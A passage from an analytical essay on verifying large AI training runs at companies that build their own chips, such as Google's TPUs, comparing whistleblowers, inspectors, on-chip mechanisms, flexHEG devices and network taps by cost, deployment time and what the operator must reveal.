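Whistleblowers and interviews need none of this equipment, but how well they work against an operator with in-house chips depends on what it is trying to hide. A training run takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 contributors in Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models and 287 in OpenAI's on GPT-4, and these lists probably leave out most data-centre staff. Misusing a signing key might take only a few people. A verifier that asked only about the keys could easily miss those few, so it should also ask the engineers what they have been training.

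Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see their employer's declarations in confidence and having them meet the verifier regularly in person, so that an employee who wanted to report something would not stand out by asking for a meeting. They also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a run. AI systems are already taking over programming work, though somebody still has to maintain the machines.

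### Does the check have to be on the chip?

The argument for on-chip mechanisms often goes from "the operator must be constrained" to "we need outside checks", and then to "the checks must be on the chip". The first step is mostly sound, since Google holds nearly all the evidence about its own training. But anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and if a law only requires notice of large runs, a good whistleblower programme and a serious penalty might be enough.

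Outside checks can also be non-technical. Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a government let them in.

The second step is much weaker. An on-chip mechanism can be more precise than any external sensor, and it can report from a building that no inspector may enter. But for in-house chips, that precision depends on keys and firmware that the operator controls unless a law removes that control. Petrie and Aarne argue that the limited security of existing chips may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. This is reasonable for Nvidia's chips in Google's data centres, but Google may not need to break the security of its own TPUs, because it controls their keys and firmware.

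The argument for on-chip mechanisms is stronger when a company other than Google operates the TPUs. If Meta runs them in its own data centre, Google can vouch for them independently of Meta, just as Nvidia can for its GPUs. On-chip mechanisms are also more useful to a foreign regulator such as the European Commission, which cannot inspect a data centre in Iowa but could demand signed reports from its chips. The regulator would then need shared control of the signing keys.

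The options also differ in what they would cost and how soon they could work.

| Check | Cost | Time needed | What the operator has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip mechanism with outside key holders | Low per chip, unless a flaw forces replacement | About four to eight years to displace older chips | Much of the chip's security design |
| flexHEG | Target of 1–2% of data-centre cost, perhaps 5% if a law required it | Under two years to design and test one version for existing chips | Little, if the device does the checking itself |
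| Taps and reruns | Target below 10% of hardware cost, ideally below 1% | Weeks or months to install, once a tested design exists | Samples of models and data, inside a sealed room |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Salaries and rewards | Could begin once a law allows it | Buildings, records and chip numbers |

The cost targets come from the people who propose the systems, and nobody has tested them in a large installation. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents would be worth $150 billion at $30,000 each, though Google probably pays less than that for its TPUs. A system costing 1% of that total would come to $1.5 billion, and one costing 10% would come to $15 billion. Research funding has been far smaller. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG work in 2024, enough to rent 32,000 chips at $2 an hour for less than three days.

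The operator's strongest objection to taps and reruns is that they could leak secrets. The verifier's machines in the isolated room would handle model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits serious. A regulator in the operator's own country could accept a simpler arrangement, with vetted inspectors and criminal penalties for leaks, because there is no need to assume that a foreign intelligence service is behind every request.

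The danger of concentrated control comes from mechanisms that can stop a data centre, such as an Interlock or an expiring licence, rather than from a network tap, which can only read traffic. Aarne and Petrie would require several parties to approve any new restriction, and would permanently allow some computing, such as work on small clusters. Those protections matter a great deal for TPUs, because a mistaken or malicious restriction could also disrupt search and other services that billions of people use. A domestic regulator has little need to take that risk, since a court can order Google to stop an illegal training run.
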